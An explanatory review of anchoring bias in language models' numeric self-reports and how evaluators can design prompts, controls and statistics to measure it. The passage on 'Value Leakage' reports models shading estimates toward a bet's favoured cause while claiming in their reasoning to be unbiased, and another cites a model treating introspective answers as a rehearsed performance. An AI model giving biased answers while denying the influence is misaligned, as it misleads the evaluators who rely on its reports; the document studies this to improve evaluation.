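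The history of the ratings fits the objection. Self-rated sentiment jumped with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model whose training relied heavily on the document describing Claude's intended character. Anthropic notes the timing without claiming that one caused the other. It also says self-reports could mislead because a model may repeat phrases from its training data, display the emotion that training rewarded, or follow the framing of the prompt.

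It treats Mythos Preview's reports as slightly more trustworthy than those of earlier models, partly because they are less formulaic. Claude Opus 4.6 opened 54% of its answers about its circumstances with the same five words, while no sequence of five words appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's answers. This makes a memorised script less likely, but the model could still have learned an attitude that it can express in many different ways.

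Training may have given the model a settled, mildly positive view of its situation that the ratings report correctly, or it may have changed only what the model says. The ratings would be consistent in both cases, so repeating the interviews cannot distinguish them. An independent measure might, and one result from the September card points toward the second explanation. Anthropic used a method that turns activations into short verbal descriptions, and in some conversations these suggested that the model was treating its introspective answers as a rehearsed performance. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a sign of serious misalignment. It also writes that character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare could all affect its results, and that it can't yet separate them.

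### The missing test with a planted number

None of the experiments described here tested whether placing an arbitrary number before a question about mood, traits or welfare moves the rating toward that number. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording and one 0–9 scale for each state.

There is some reason to expect that a number in the prompt would shift these ratings. Martorell and Bianchi got more varied digits when they sampled the models' answers according to their probabilities than when they always took the most probable one, so the models must often have given substantial probability to more than one digit. Owusu and Feldman found that models that spread their probability in this way were easier to anchor on factual questions.

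## Can a model notice or resist the pull of a number?

Asking a model whether a number moved its answer is unreliable, because models often fail to report influences that experiments can detect. Telling the model to ignore the number is also unreliable. Instructions, reasoning and extra estimates have helped in some tests and done harm in others. Keeping the number out of the context works better. Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual estimates and yes-or-no decisions, not from self-reports.

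### Asking the model what influenced it

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a study by an independent researcher, had two Claude models estimate 30 quantities and list anything in the prompt that could bias the estimate. One prompt said that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true figure. The researcher predicted that the models would name the anchor more often in lists written before the estimate than in lists written after it. The prediction failed, and the models named the anchor in 100% of the lists written before and 99.4% of those written after.

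The models named the anchor almost every time, both in the 8 combinations of question and model where it moved the median estimate at least 15% toward itself and in the 52 where it did not. They had been asked what *could* bias an estimate, and a planted figure could, so their answers were correct but didn't show whether they could tell when the anchor had affected them.

In a follow-up, the researcher asked the models to list only what had changed their estimate. The models now named the anchor in 8.9% of the lists written before the estimate and 5.0% of those written after. They named it for 10 of the 24 estimates that had shifted at least 15% toward the anchor and for 15 of the 336 that had not.

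An admission was therefore evidence that an estimate had shifted, since 40% of the estimates with an admission had shifted, compared with 6.7% of all estimates. The lack of an admission was much weaker evidence that an estimate had not shifted, since 4.2% of the estimates without one had. If anchors had shifted half of all estimates, and the models had made admissions at the same rates for shifted and unshifted estimates, 38% of the estimates without an admission would still have been shifted.

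Even this modest ability is uncertain. In seven of the eight combinations where the anchor worked, the model's median estimate was the anchor itself, and models may report adopting a number more readily than drifting toward one. Some of the 24 shifts may have been random variation between runs. The follow-up used a stricter rule for what counted as naming the anchor. When the researcher rescored a sample of 60 lists with the original rule, the models no longer named the anchor more often where it had worked. The study's reviewers were AI models. Its safest result, which held under both scoring rules, is that "could" and "did" questions get very different answers.

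The prompt can also influence the model's account of itself. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered the activations of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions. When the examples in the prompt came from the wrong source, the reports shifted toward answers that fit that source. If an evaluator includes a sample account of influence in the prompt, the model may repeat that account.

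### When the reasoning denies an influence

Models that reason before answering sometimes state, without being asked, that they are ignoring part of the prompt. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such statements are true. They asked models for the most accurate possible estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round.

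The threshold was the model's median answer without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, half of its answers should have fallen on the good side. About 90% did for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 58% did for GPT-5.6.

Anchoring doesn't explain this bias, because both versions of the prompt contained the same threshold and a pull toward it would have cancelled out. Betley and colleagues attribute the bias to the models' own values, though sycophancy may explain some of it. The models' descriptions of their reasoning are the part of the result that matters for anchoring.

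In one example, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million to help the good cause. According to the summary of its reasoning, the estimate went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. At 48 million, the model called this its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

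Betley and colleagues couldn't tell which individual answers were biased, but they could calculate how many must have been. The Claude models admitted bias, or at least mentioned it as a possibility, in too few responses to account for all the biased answers, so a large share of those answers must have come with a claim to be unbiased. The researchers also examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and found that the model almost never acknowledged the bet's influence there.

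A model that falsely denies being influenced by the number may be unaware of the influence or may be hiding it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A model's claim that it ignored the number therefore can't replace a control run without the number. The changing estimates in the model's reasoning revealed more than its comments about them, so an evaluator who can read the reasoning should look at the estimates first.

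### Telling the model to ignore the number

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore a supplied prediction reduced anchoring. Both models are now several generations old. The test used 12 questions from a prediction game, each with a relevant fact and a prediction attributed to a person. One question was about the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon, with a prediction of either 60 or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 degrees apart with it. Lou and Sun found no significant improvement overall, although GPT-4o's gap more than halved on one question.

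Later results are mixed. A warning stopped GPT-4.1's marks from following the size of an earlier score, but the marks were still lower when an earlier score was present. Betley and colleagues had coding agents mark answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of several models. The agents gave higher marks to answers attributed to more capable models. An instruction to mark fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

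An instruction can also change an answer without restoring the one the model would have given if it hadn't seen the information. Jhang told models how a short scenario had turned out and asked how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. People usually answer too high. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower answers on average than their own predictions in conversations that didn't reveal the outcome. Without the instruction, Sonnet 5.5's answers were 3.9 points higher. Jhang couldn't identify the cause of the low answers.

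### Reasoning and second thoughts

Lou and Sun also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, for general principles before the answer, and for reflection on a first answer. On the Ottawa question, GPT-4o's gap stayed between 14.8 and 15.9 degrees.

Huang and colleagues tested a wider set of remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of SynAnchors questions on which each model was anchored.

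| Remedy | What it changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Caution | Asks the model to think carefully first | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge | Adds a helpful fact, but not the answer | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second turn | Lets the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on its own unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
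| Altered decoding (two versions) | Contrasts the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
| Two-phase reasoning | Has the model set a standard for its answer, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only two-phase reasoning brought a large improvement, and only for Llama. For Qwen, two-phase reasoning lowered anchoring from 43.3% to 34.5% on the two-step questions but raised it from 35% to 50% on questions with a stray number. Some of that rise may come from more erratic answers, since the stray-number score counts any change.

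Two other findings seem to suggest that reasoning helps models resist an anchor, but both have another explanation. DeepSeek-R1 tended to mention the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it wasn't anchored. Huang and colleagues suggest that other information had diluted the anchor, but a model that could already answer the question without the anchor would probably also mention it less. In the giraffe experiment, longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side of the threshold, so the length of the reasoning may just reflect where that estimate fell.

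Reasoning helps when the model can calculate the answer. On one set of probability problems, Jhang found that four models were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points when they answered directly and by 0.8 when they worked through the arithmetic. A model asked to rate its mood has no comparable calculation to do. A model asked for its confidence in an answer can check its work first, but that may change the confidence the evaluator wanted to measure.

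### Showing a high and a low anchor together

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On 8 of the 12 questions, the predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's unanchored answer, and its new answers were very close to the unanchored ones. For Ottawa, it answered 68.5 degrees on average, compared with 68.0 with no prediction. On the other four questions, its answers were still far from the unanchored ones. On one, the average was 16 without predictions and 22 with both.

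The simple model of anchoring from the first section explains this pattern. If two anchors $a_L$ and $a_H$ pull equally, the reported number is

$$r = (1-w)\,s + w\,\frac{a_L + a_H}{2}.$$

The bias disappears only when the unanchored answer $s$ is halfway between the anchors. If a confidence question mentions 60 and 100 and the total pull is 0.25, an answer of 80 stays at 80, but 95 becomes about 91 and 50 becomes 57.5. As with a single anchor, the difference between confident and doubtful answers shrinks by a quarter, even if the average looks right. To choose anchors on either side of the unanchored answer, an evaluator also has to ask the question without anchors first, which makes the anchors unnecessary.

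### Asking for five estimates

Jhang tested a remedy that changes the form of the answer. Instead of one number, the model gives five estimates $y_m$ with weights $w_m$ that add up to 1, and software computes the weighted average:

$$\bar{y} = \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m\,y_m.$$

Asking a model for five estimates is meant to make it consider several values and so depend less on any one of them. With anchors labelled as random, Qwen3-8B's average anchoring index fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's answers were typically about 32% higher after the high anchor than after the low one, and gpt-oss-120b's were about 17% higher. Jhang reports both changes as descriptions, not as confirmed effects.

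A model that would have ignored the anchor may include it when it has to give five answers. Giving the right answer four times and the anchor once, with equal weights, would have been enough to give gpt-oss-120b an index of about 0.20, though it may not have answered this way. A model that usually copies the anchor, however, has to give other numbers too unless it repeats itself.

The format caused a similar problem when the prompt contained the answer. Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, which should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. On the probability problems mentioned above, the average error was 10.5 points with five weighted estimates, twice as large as with a direct answer. Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points compared with asking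 for estimates alone. The averaging method made little difference, since taking a plain average of the same five numbers changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

### Less copying, more error

In a later experiment, Jhang tested whether a smaller response scale would stop models from repeating numbers in the prompt. Four models solved word problems like those in which Qwen3-8B had often repeated a stated percentage. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. On the 0-to-100 scale, 31% of answers repeated a number from the problem. On the two smaller scales, 1 to 2% did, but the average error was 6.8 points higher.

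Some of the fall in copying was inevitable, because a model can't answer 30 on a scale that ends at 13. Jhang also converted every answer to a percentage and counted those that came close to a percentage in the problem. By this measure, the smaller scales made no significant difference. A model could be converting a percentage from the problem to the new scale, or landing near one by chance.

A model that copies less does not necessarily measure better, because it can be wrong in other ways. Suppose the right answer is 50% and the problem mentions 60%. A model that copies the 60% is off by 10 points. If a scale from 0 to 13 leads it to answer 3 instead, it avoids copying but is off by 27 points, since 3 out of 13 is 23%. An average anchoring index of zero doesn't establish accuracy either, since a model that answered at random would also have one.

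Jhang could detect the larger error because the problems had correct answers. With mood ratings, an evaluator would see only that the model had stopped repeating numbers from the prompt and might conclude that the ratings had improved. An earlier, exploratory experiment could have led to the same mistake even with correct answers, because Qwen3-8B copied less and also made smaller errors on the smaller scales. The larger test with four models did not confirm the gain in accuracy.

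### Keeping the number out of the context

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. They used 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. A blind version of each prompt left both out. They measured how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" in logits; a difference of 1 logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from those given to the blind prompts.

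| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The original plus a version without them, with an instruction to use only that version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although the average differences between groups mostly shrank. An evaluator who looked only at group averages could have concluded that the instructions worked. The last row shows that adding a clean version of the prompt isn't enough if the original stays in the context.

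Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, the models used the tool in only 24 to 30% of cases. When the researchers supplied the answer from a copy that was blind to race and gender, the models usually adopted it, and their decisions were closer to the blind decisions than they were with no intervention.

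A model that has seen the biasing information can still reject its blind copy's answer. In a second experiment, about disputes between the user and someone else, both models followed the blind copy more often when the copy sided with the user. Using the blind copy's answer directly is therefore safer.

These experiments did not involve numbers, and both models are old, so they don't show how much an instruction would reduce a numeric anchor. But blinding works for any text, including numbers, because text outside the context can't affect the probabilities of the next token.

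For a self-report, the unanchored control is the answer from a copy of the model given the same context without the number. A fresh copy with no history would not see an earlier mood rating, but it would also lack the conversation the evaluator is asking about.

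## How can an evaluation ask for a number without supplying it?

An evaluator can rarely remove every number from a prompt, because a numeric answer needs a scale. The practical aim is to remove unnecessary numbers, vary the rest, and measure how much they still affect the answer.

### State the target and list the numbers

The evaluator should start by writing down the target quantity, including the time it refers to. For confidence, this might be "the probability that the answer the model has just given is correct", and for mood, "the model's state at the end of its last reply". The choice of target determines which numbers count as evidence. For example, the accuracy of similar models belongs in the prompt if the evaluator wants the best available forecast, but not if they want the model's own impression.

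The next step is to print the complete text that reaches the model and mark every number in it. Checking the template is not enough, because software may add earlier turns, retrieved documents or a label such as "Question 7 of 10". Word limits, attempt numbers, numbered answer options and numbers written as words also count.

For each number in the prompt, the evaluator can ask whether the model needs it to give the rating. The model doesn't need a pass mark, because software can apply that afterwards, and it usually doesn't need an example value. The prompts in *BAS* (2026), a study of how to evaluate stated confidence, show the format with the placeholder `<number between 0 and 1>`. Numbers that belong to the task, such as those in a word problem, have to stay, but the evaluator can check whether ratings match them more often than chance.

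Completed examples may not be worth their risk. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the error of stated confidence with and without three examples in the prompt. For all three models tested, the examples slightly reduced the error on mathematics problems but increased it on trivia questions.

Some small models give a rating only if the prompt includes a completed example. For these models, the evaluator can draw a new example value at random for each question and record it, so that the data can be checked for anchoring. Using one fixed value is riskier. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, very high example scores pushed ratings toward 8, 9 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and two identical examples narrowed the spread of ratings. The example scores were chosen partly by how well the resulting ratings correlated with answer probabilities,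 which cannot rule out anchoring.

### Vary the numbers that have to stay

A prompt that asks for a rating usually has to state the ends of the scale. Dai and Wang changed the numbers at the ends but kept the labels "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty". An evaluator can use the same pair of labels on scales from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 20, convert both sets of ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compare them. The 0 to 20 scale is a reasonable second choice because its advantage for GPT-5.2 was the same at three temperatures and under two changes to the prompt.

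Converting the ratings cannot reveal a pull toward the same end of every scale, but reversing the scale can. Let $x$ be the model's confidence from 0 to 1, and suppose that the printed 0 pulls every rating with strength $w$. On the normal scale the model reports $(1-w)x$. On a scale where 0 means certainly correct, it reports $(1-w)(1-x)$, which converts back to $x + w(1-x)$. The difference between the two results is

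$$x + w(1-x) - (1-w)x = w.$$

If $x$ is 0.75 and $w$ is 0.2, the two versions give 0.60 and 0.80. A pull toward the top of the scale gives a difference of $-w$, and a pull toward the middle gives no difference. The test fails if the model overlooks the reversal, so the evaluator should check that the two sets of ratings rank the answers in a similar order. Reversing the end labels slightly lowered the quality of GPT-5.2's ratings in Dai and Wang's study, so the reversed scale is better as a test than as the regular question.

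### Ask in a separate call and read the distribution

The evaluator can keep earlier ratings out of the context by asking for each rating in a separate copy of the conversation up to the point of interest, then discarding that copy. The model's answer or draft should stay in the same position in every version, because moving it between the model's turn and the user's can change the rating even when the numbers don't change.

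If the interface gives access to probabilities, the evaluator should record the probability of every possible answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for every percentage from 0 to 100. If the tokenizer splits "85" into two tokens, its probability is the probability of "8", times the probability of "5" after "8", times the probability that the number ends there. Without access to probabilities, the evaluator can ask many times at a temperature above zero and count how often each answer appears.

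The shape of the distribution can distinguish copying from a general shift. Suppose an example answer of 30 in the prompt lowers average confidence from 74 to 62. The model may have lowered every rating by 12 points, or it may have copied the 30 in 27% of its answers and left the others unchanged. Both would give the same average, but only copying would produce a spike at 30.

### Rewriting a confidence prompt

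Kumaran's numeric prompt printed 0 and 100 three times each and gave 70 as an example of moderate confidence. A version with fewer numbers could read:

> How likely is it that the answer you gave above is correct, rather than incorrect? Reply with a whole number from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). Use this format and write nothing else:
>
> Confidence: `<whole number>`

The revised prompt omits the 70 because the labelled ends already define a probability scale. It states the ends only once, since repeating them adds no information and could strengthen any pull toward them. Their labels are now symmetrical, so 50 means an even chance.

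The question asks how likely the answer is to be correct, which is the target quantity, not how confident the model feels. It mentions both outcomes because a one-sided question can encourage agreement. Bhattacharya and Isen (2008), in *On Inferring Demand for Health Care in the Presence of Anchoring*, asked Stanford students whether they would have visited the student health centre if it had charged a fee. A yes-or-no question raised the share who said they would by 11.7 percentage points compared with neutral wording. Language models may not respond in the same way, but mentioning both outcomes adds only a few words.

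The placeholder shows where the number goes without supplying one. The prompt keeps the request for a whole number because, in Dai and Wang's pilot, about 8% of responses to prompts without it contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90", which software may misread or drop.

### Testing for a pull

To test whether the 70 had any effect, the evaluator needs several versions of the prompt that differ only in the example. Removing the 70 does not show that it had one.

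| Version | Example in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored control | None | Gives the rating without an example |
| Non-numeric control | "Confidence: XX" | Measures the effect of having an example at all |
| Low number | "Confidence: 30" | Gives the index, together with the high number |
| High number | "Confidence: 90" | Gives the index, together with the low number |

In a full test, the evaluator would draw the low values at random from a range such as 20 to 40 and the high values from 80 to 100. A single value could give an unusual result, because copying has more effect on numbers that the model already tends to give. The low and high versions of the prompt measure the effect of an example, which the model could take as a hint about typical ratings. To test an irrelevant anchor, the evaluator would need another pair of versions that attribute the numbers to a random-number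 generator.

Economists have used a similar design to measure household spending. Van Soest and Hurd (2008), in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*, analysed a survey that asked a random group of people how much their family spent, without mentioning an amount. This open question was the unanchored control. The survey asked others straight away whether they spent a given amount or more, with the first amount chosen at random.

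Each questionnaire needs its own test because the effect of the first amount varies between such surveys. *Anchoring Effects in the HRS* (Hurd, 1997) reports that the median estimate of monthly spending rose from about \$860 to \$1,490 when the first amount rose from \$500 to \$5,000, an index of 0.14. But *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data* (2024) found only a small effect on reported wealth in a 1998 survey and concluded that it was not a major concern.

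The non-numeric control matters because any added text can change a rating. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, irrelevant sentences, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised average confidence from 8.43 to 8.65 out of 10. Praise raised it to 8.81 and criticism to 8.61, although none of the added sentences contained a number. An evaluator who added an example with a high number and compared the result only with the plain control could mistake this kind of rise for anchoring.

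### Treating each wording as one test

The evaluator should repeat the whole comparison with several wordings of the question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that prompt templates influenced models' logits more than the questions themselves did. In *Anchors in the Machine*, the anchor's effect on Llama-2-7B varied widely and sometimes reversed.

Asking a thousand questions with one wording gives a precise estimate for that wording but little information about others. Suppose five wordings give indices of 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.45. Their average is 0.30, and a 95% confidence interval that treats each wording as one observation runs from 0.15 to 0.45. Pooling the individual answers as if they were independent would give a much narrower interval and hide how much the index varies between wordings.

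Whether a result is statistically significant can depend on the unit of analysis. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, and an interval computed over the experiment's individual cells excluded zero. When the questions were the unit of analysis instead, the result just missed significance ($p = 0.057$), so the researchers described the effect as directional rather than established.

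Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates and found smaller differences between templates when a judge model scored the answers than when software required an exact match. Self-reported numbers can be phrased in fewer ways, but a similar problem can arise if software discards "about 60" and keeps "95". The average would then rise without any change in the model's confidence. The evaluator should count discarded answers separately for each version of the prompt.

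### A worked correction

Consider an invented test in which average confidence is 62 with an example of 30, 80 with an example of 90, and 74 with no example. The anchoring index is

$$\frac{80-62}{90-30} = \frac{18}{60} = 0.30.$$

If average confidence changes along a straight line as the example value $n$ changes, the line through the two results is

$$r = 53 + 0.3n.$$

An example number should not change the model's rating if it equals the rating the model would have given anyway, so the evaluator can estimate the unanchored rating by finding where $r = n$. This gives $0.7n = 53$, or $n \approx 75.7$, which is close to the control's 74. If each average has a standard error of one point, the gap of 1.7 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.5, so it could easily be chance. The gap could also come from including any example at all, in which case the non-numeric control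 should give an average near 75.7.

This is the simple model of anchoring from the first section. Economists Joseph Herriges and Jason Shogren proposed the same equation in 1996 for surveys of what people would pay for environmental benefits. It assumes that the pull is equally strong at every example value. This assumption can fail. In Hurd's data on house values, raising the first amount from \$50,000 to \$100,000 had little effect on the answers of people who did not manage their household's finances, but raising it to \$150,000 had a clear effect.

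The correction is misleading when only one of the examples shifts the rating. If the high example had left confidence at 74 while the low example still lowered it to 62, the line would be $r = 56 + 0.2n$ and the estimate would be 70, four points below the control. This is a realistic risk for confidence ratings, which are often near the top of the scale. Adding a third example value, such as 60, can show whether the relationship is linear.

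A straight line does not guarantee a correct estimate, because the pull may vary between answers. Suppose half the answers have an unanchored rating of 90 and a pull of 0.1, and the other half have an unanchored rating of 58 and a pull of 0.5. The average ratings after examples of 30, 60 and 90 are 64, 73 and 82. These lie exactly on a line, but the line gives an estimate of 78.6 for the unanchored average, which is actually 74. The correction gives too little weight to the answers the anchor moves most. Hurd found that less certain people were easier to anchor, and Bhattacharya and Isen also found differences between groups. Estimating the pull separately for groups of similar questions would reduce this error.

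Bhattacharya and Isen used a geometric version of the model, in which the logarithm of the rating is a weighted average of the logarithms of the example number and the rating the language model would give without it. This version gives an estimate of 77.2 in the invented test. They preferred it because the straight-line correction can produce a negative willingness to pay. For confidence, the straight-line correction can produce a rating above 100. If the language model answers 100 after an example of 30, the corrected rating is $(100-9)/0.7 = 130$. The correction is therefore suitable only for averages, and even then the control gives a better estimate whenever the evaluator can run it.

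Randomizing the example values does not remove the bias either. The average of 62 and 80 is 71, three points below the control, because the two examples average 60. Bhattacharya and Isen randomly assigned students starting fees of \$5, \$20, \$35 or \$50, and found that the pooled estimate of what students would pay was still about 9% too high. Randomizing lets evaluators measure the examples' effect, but they still have to correct for it.

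### How large a pull is too large?

The evaluator should decide before the test how much anchoring is acceptable, because a bias is easier to excuse once the results are known. The limit can be based on the decision that the ratings will inform. For example, if a change of more than three points in average confidence would matter, and other evaluators might reasonably use examples anywhere between 30 and 90, the limit for the index is $3/60 = 0.05$. When the decision depends on a pass mark, the share of decisions that change is a better criterion than the change in the average.

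The evaluator should then compare the confidence interval with the limit. A measure passes if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the evaluator needs to test more wordings. The measure in the earlier example, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.45, would fail a limit of 0.05. A statistically insignificant result is not enough to pass, because a small test can easily miss a large pull.

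A stable rating may still be useless, so the evaluator also needs a minimum standard for how well the rating tracks what it is supposed to measure. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence barely changed when they reworded the instruction to answer. But on a set of science questions, it scored only 0.03 for sensitivity, which measures whether ratings differ more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For confidence, the minimum might be an AUROC clearly above 0.5.

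Comparing the ratings with a trivial baseline helps show whether a good score means anything. Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, re-examined a study that compared Claude's answers to opinion polls with those of people in different countries. A hypothetical model that gave every option equal probability, without reading the questions, matched people's answers better than Claude did in 53.8% of the countries. For self-reports, a suitable baseline is one that always gives the tested model's most common rating.

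A published result should include the complete prompt, the model version, the sampling settings and the limit fixed in advance, so that someone else can repeat the test. It should also give the average for each version of the prompt, the index for each wording and the share of answers the software could not read. Dai and Wang also recommend inspecting the distribution of ratings before interpreting any measure of calibration.

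### What the changes cost

Replacing numbers with words does not give a neutral scale, because "probably correct" may mean 60% to one model and 80% to another. Words can also carry less information. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* had GPT-4.1-nano answer each question 16 times and weighted its answers by its stated confidence. The combined answer was right 78.3% of the time with scores from 0 to 10, 75.3% with three verbal levels, and 73.1% with no confidence ratings. Part of the difference between scores and words may come from having 11 options instead of three.

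Removing examples also has a drawback, because an example can help different models use 70 to mean the same thing. Without one, two models in the same state may use different parts of the scale. For confidence, the evaluator can adjust each model's ratings using its accuracy on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* adjusted answer probabilities in this way, using 1,000 questions from outside the main experiment. Mood ratings have no correct answers to check against, so changes within one model are easier to interpret than differences between models.

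Changing the wording also makes new results no longer directly comparable with older ones. Survey researchers usually solve this by running the old and new questions side by side for a time. An evaluator can do the same by giving both prompts to the same models and reporting both sets of ratings.

Reusing an old prompt can also distort comparisons over time. Hurd describes two rounds of a survey that asked people who couldn't or wouldn't state the value of their shares whether it was \$25,000 or more. Between the rounds, the median among people who gave an exact figure rose from \$18,000 to \$26,000. The median from the \$25,000 question was higher than the median of the exact figures in the first round, as anchoring would predict, and about the same in the second. The unchanged question therefore made the growth in share values look smaller. Similarly, a fixed example of 90 in a prompt could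 hide an improvement in a model whose unanchored ratings rose from 70 to 90.

### Measuring without a stated number

A paired choice avoids numbers. The evaluator can show a model two of its answers and ask which is more likely to be correct, or describe two tasks and ask which it would rather do. Asking in both orders reveals any preference for the first or second position. Many such choices produce a ranking but not an absolute level of confidence or preference, so a model might rank all its answers perfectly even if most of them are wrong. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 questions, although a well-chosen sample of pairs is usually enough.

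A single comparison with a random number can recover a level. In the simple model of anchoring, the reported value $r$, the unanchored value $s$ and the anchor $a$ satisfy

$$r - a = (1-w)(s-a).$$

$r$ and $s$ are therefore on the same side of the anchor unless the pull is complete. Bhattacharya and Isen use this reasoning to take the first answer in each series at face value. An evaluator could ask in separate calls whether the model's confidence is above or below 40, 60, 80 and so on, without requesting an exact figure. The number at which the model answers "above" and "below" equally often is an estimate of the median. This would fail if the model tended to choose "above", or whichever option came first, so half the questions should reverse the order.

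Behaviour can show confidence without a rating. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models multiple-choice questions with an additional option to abstain. The researchers then modelled how the probability of abstaining depended on confidence $C$, measured earlier from the answer probabilities. In its simplest form, leaving out question difficulty, the model is

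$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C)}}.$$

The model's implicit threshold is $C = -\beta_0/\beta_C$, the point at which it is equally likely to abstain or answer. Raising or lowering the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B also changed how often it abstained.

How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt's wording. In one study, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which probably made the models more cautious. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of questions, too few for the researchers to include it in the analysis. Stating explicit stakes can also put numbers back into the prompt. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds 75%. The evaluator could instead say in words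 that a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but the threshold would then be unknown.

Comparing a model's ratings of its mood and traits with its behaviour also tests whether the ratings mean anything outside the questionnaire. Pikuliak describes a study that gave language models a political quiz and tested them on detecting hate speech and misinformation. The two models that differed most on the detection tasks fell in the same quarter of the quiz's political map. If a model's rating of its interest in a task is meaningful, a model that gives a task a high rating should tend to choose it over an alternative.

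An evaluation can measure a model's confidence in an answer from the probability the model assigns to it, without asking a confidence question that might supply a number. This works only for confidence in an answer, and some companies don't provide the probabilities. An evaluation can also ask the model to judge whether its own answer is true and read the probability of "true". This avoids a numeric scale too, but it still depends on the question's wording, and its performance varies. On the trivia questions in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, it had a lower error than stated confidence for Olmo-3-7B (0.17 compared with 0.27) but a higher one for Qwen3-8B (0.33 compared with 0.25).

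In five of six comparisons in that study, probes had a lower error than confidence stated without examples. Probes require access to the model's activations and, for confidence, a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Numbers in the rating question cannot affect the result of a probe applied to activations from before that question, but numbers earlier in the conversation still can.

Where a probe reads a model's activations also determines what it can measure. Xia and colleagues tested a probe that read them at the end of the question, before the model wrote an answer. It had a sensitivity of 0.00 because it gave the same confidence whatever the answer was. A probe that read the activations at the end of the answer had a sensitivity of 0.21, the highest of the ten methods on the science questions.
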